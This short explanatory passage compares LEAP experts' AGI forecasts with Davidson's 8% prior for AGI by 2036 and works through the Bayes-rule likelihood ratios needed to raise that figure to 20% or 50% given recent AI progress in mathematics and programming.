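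LEAP's experts consider AGI before 2100 four times as likely as Davidson did, largely because he deliberately ignored how capable AI had become. He meant his figure as a starting point for people to adjust. By Bayes' rule, raising his 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to 20% requires evidence about three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Raising it to 50% requires a ratio of more than eleven. Both ratios should now be a little larger, because almost six of Davidson's sixteen years have passed without AGI. AI's results in mathematics and programming since 2025 could easily justify the smaller increase. Whether they justify the larger one depends on how much of the remaining work resembles mathematics and programming.
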